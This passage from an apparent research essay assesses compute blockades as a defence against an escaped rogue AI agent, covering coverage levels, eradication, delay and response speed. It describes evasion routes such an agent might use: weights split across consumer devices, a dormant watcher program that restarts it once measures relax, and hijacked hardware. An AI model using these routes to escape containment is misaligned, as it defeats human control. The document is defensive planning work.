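In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is more pessimistic about defence by AI at or above human level. Byrnes argues that good systems would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems enough to let them act freely. The point about trust seems especially relevant here, because even a company with a million accelerators needs permission to search a stranger's servers, while a rogue agent would act without it.

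Scher and colleagues argue that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but that attackers could have capable AI before defenders finish. They suggest that defence against biological weapons may never catch up.

The defenders' advantage is therefore probably large in computer security, where they can use stronger models to find and fix flaws before an agent running on older hardware finds them. That advantage depends on the fixes reaching small companies that rarely update their systems. In biology the advantage may matter little, and a few nodes might be enough to give harmful advice to a human accomplice. A blockade would offer little protection against that kind of threat, whether it allowed 160 H100e or only eight.

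### Eradication, limited size and delay

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a rogue AI, which may leave it alive but unable to operate freely, from neutralising the threat completely. Denying the AI computing power and shutting down parts of the network both belong to the middle of three classes of response, ordered by severity. The most severe class includes cutting off electricity, which could endanger billions of people. For a compute blockade, one can add the more modest aim of slowing the AI down while defenders prepare.

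Eradication requires the highest coverage, and coverage alone can't achieve it. In the smaller pool, the organisers would need more than 99.9984% coverage to be sure of denying the agent even one node, and the agent could still buy or hijack hardware. A dormant copy doesn't need an accelerator, because its weights can be stored on an ordinary disk. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the agent when it detects that governments are relaxing their measures. A blockade that relied on coverage to keep such an agent from returning would have to last indefinitely.

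To eradicate an agent, removing its copies quickly helps more than recruiting the last few providers into the blockade, because survival in the growth model depends mainly on the removal rate. An organiser with that goal should therefore probably spend any additional money on detection, although blockade members can also help with detection by sharing what they learn about suspicious customers.

A partial blockade is best suited to limiting the agent's size. With a 3.2% share of the residual, the agent would have about 1,600 H100e at 90% coverage of the smaller pool and 160 at 99%. In the larger pool the figures are 16,000 and 1,600. Coverage of 90% to 99% would therefore rule out a training run the size of Grok 4's on any reasonable timescale. In the larger pool, though, 90% would still allow a GPT-4-sized run in under six weeks if the agent could pay for it and find the hardware in one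 place. The organisers could probably verify coverage at the lower end of this range. But they would have to keep raising coverage as the pool grows, and keep the blockade in place until defenders had dealt with the surviving copies. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early returns the threat to roughly its original size.

Much lower coverage can still cause a useful delay, at least to training. Raising coverage of the smaller pool from 90% to 99% adds about three and a half months to a GPT-4-sized run, if the agent gets all the computing power left uncovered. The delay matters less to an agent willing to wait for better open-weight models.

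How much a blockade delays a growing population depends on how the agent searches for providers. At the growth rates used earlier, the agent grows from one node to 100 in about 58 days without a blockade. With 50% coverage, this takes 154 days if the agent searches blindly, but the blockade barely slows an agent that knows which providers are open. Most of the delay therefore comes early, before the agent has learned this.

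Police seizures of websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working, give some idea of how long the effects of a partial measure last. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) studied two waves of these seizures, which began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did all of those seized in the second, typically within two days. The returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The first wave cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

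A rogue agent would probably need longer than that to recover, because a node of accelerators is harder to replace than a web address. But it might lose less, since much of the damage to the DDoS sellers came from customers who didn't follow them to their new sites. The comparison suggests that a loose blockade would set an agent back by weeks or months, and by less each time organisers repeat it.

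Speed may therefore matter as much as coverage. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI still depends on hardware that defenders can identify and hasn't yet set up backups. In the growth model, an agent that starts with one node has about 11 after 30 days and is by then very unlikely to die out by chance. Providers could act in the first few days if they had agreed in advance whom to warn and how to cut off a customer. If they first had to negotiate for a month, the agent would already be spread over several companies.
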